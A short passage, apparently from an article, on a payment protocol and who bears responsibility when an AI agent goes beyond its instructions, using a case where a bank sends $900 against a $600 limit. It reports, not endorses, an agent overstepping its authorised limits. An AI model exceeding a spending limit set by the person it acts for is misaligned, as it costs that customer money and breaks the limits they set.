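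The protocol does not by itself settle Chia's question of who bears responsibility when an agent goes beyond its instructions. But it would weaken the banks' main excuse, because a bank that could read the $600 limit and sent $900 anyway would struggle to argue that the customer should pay.
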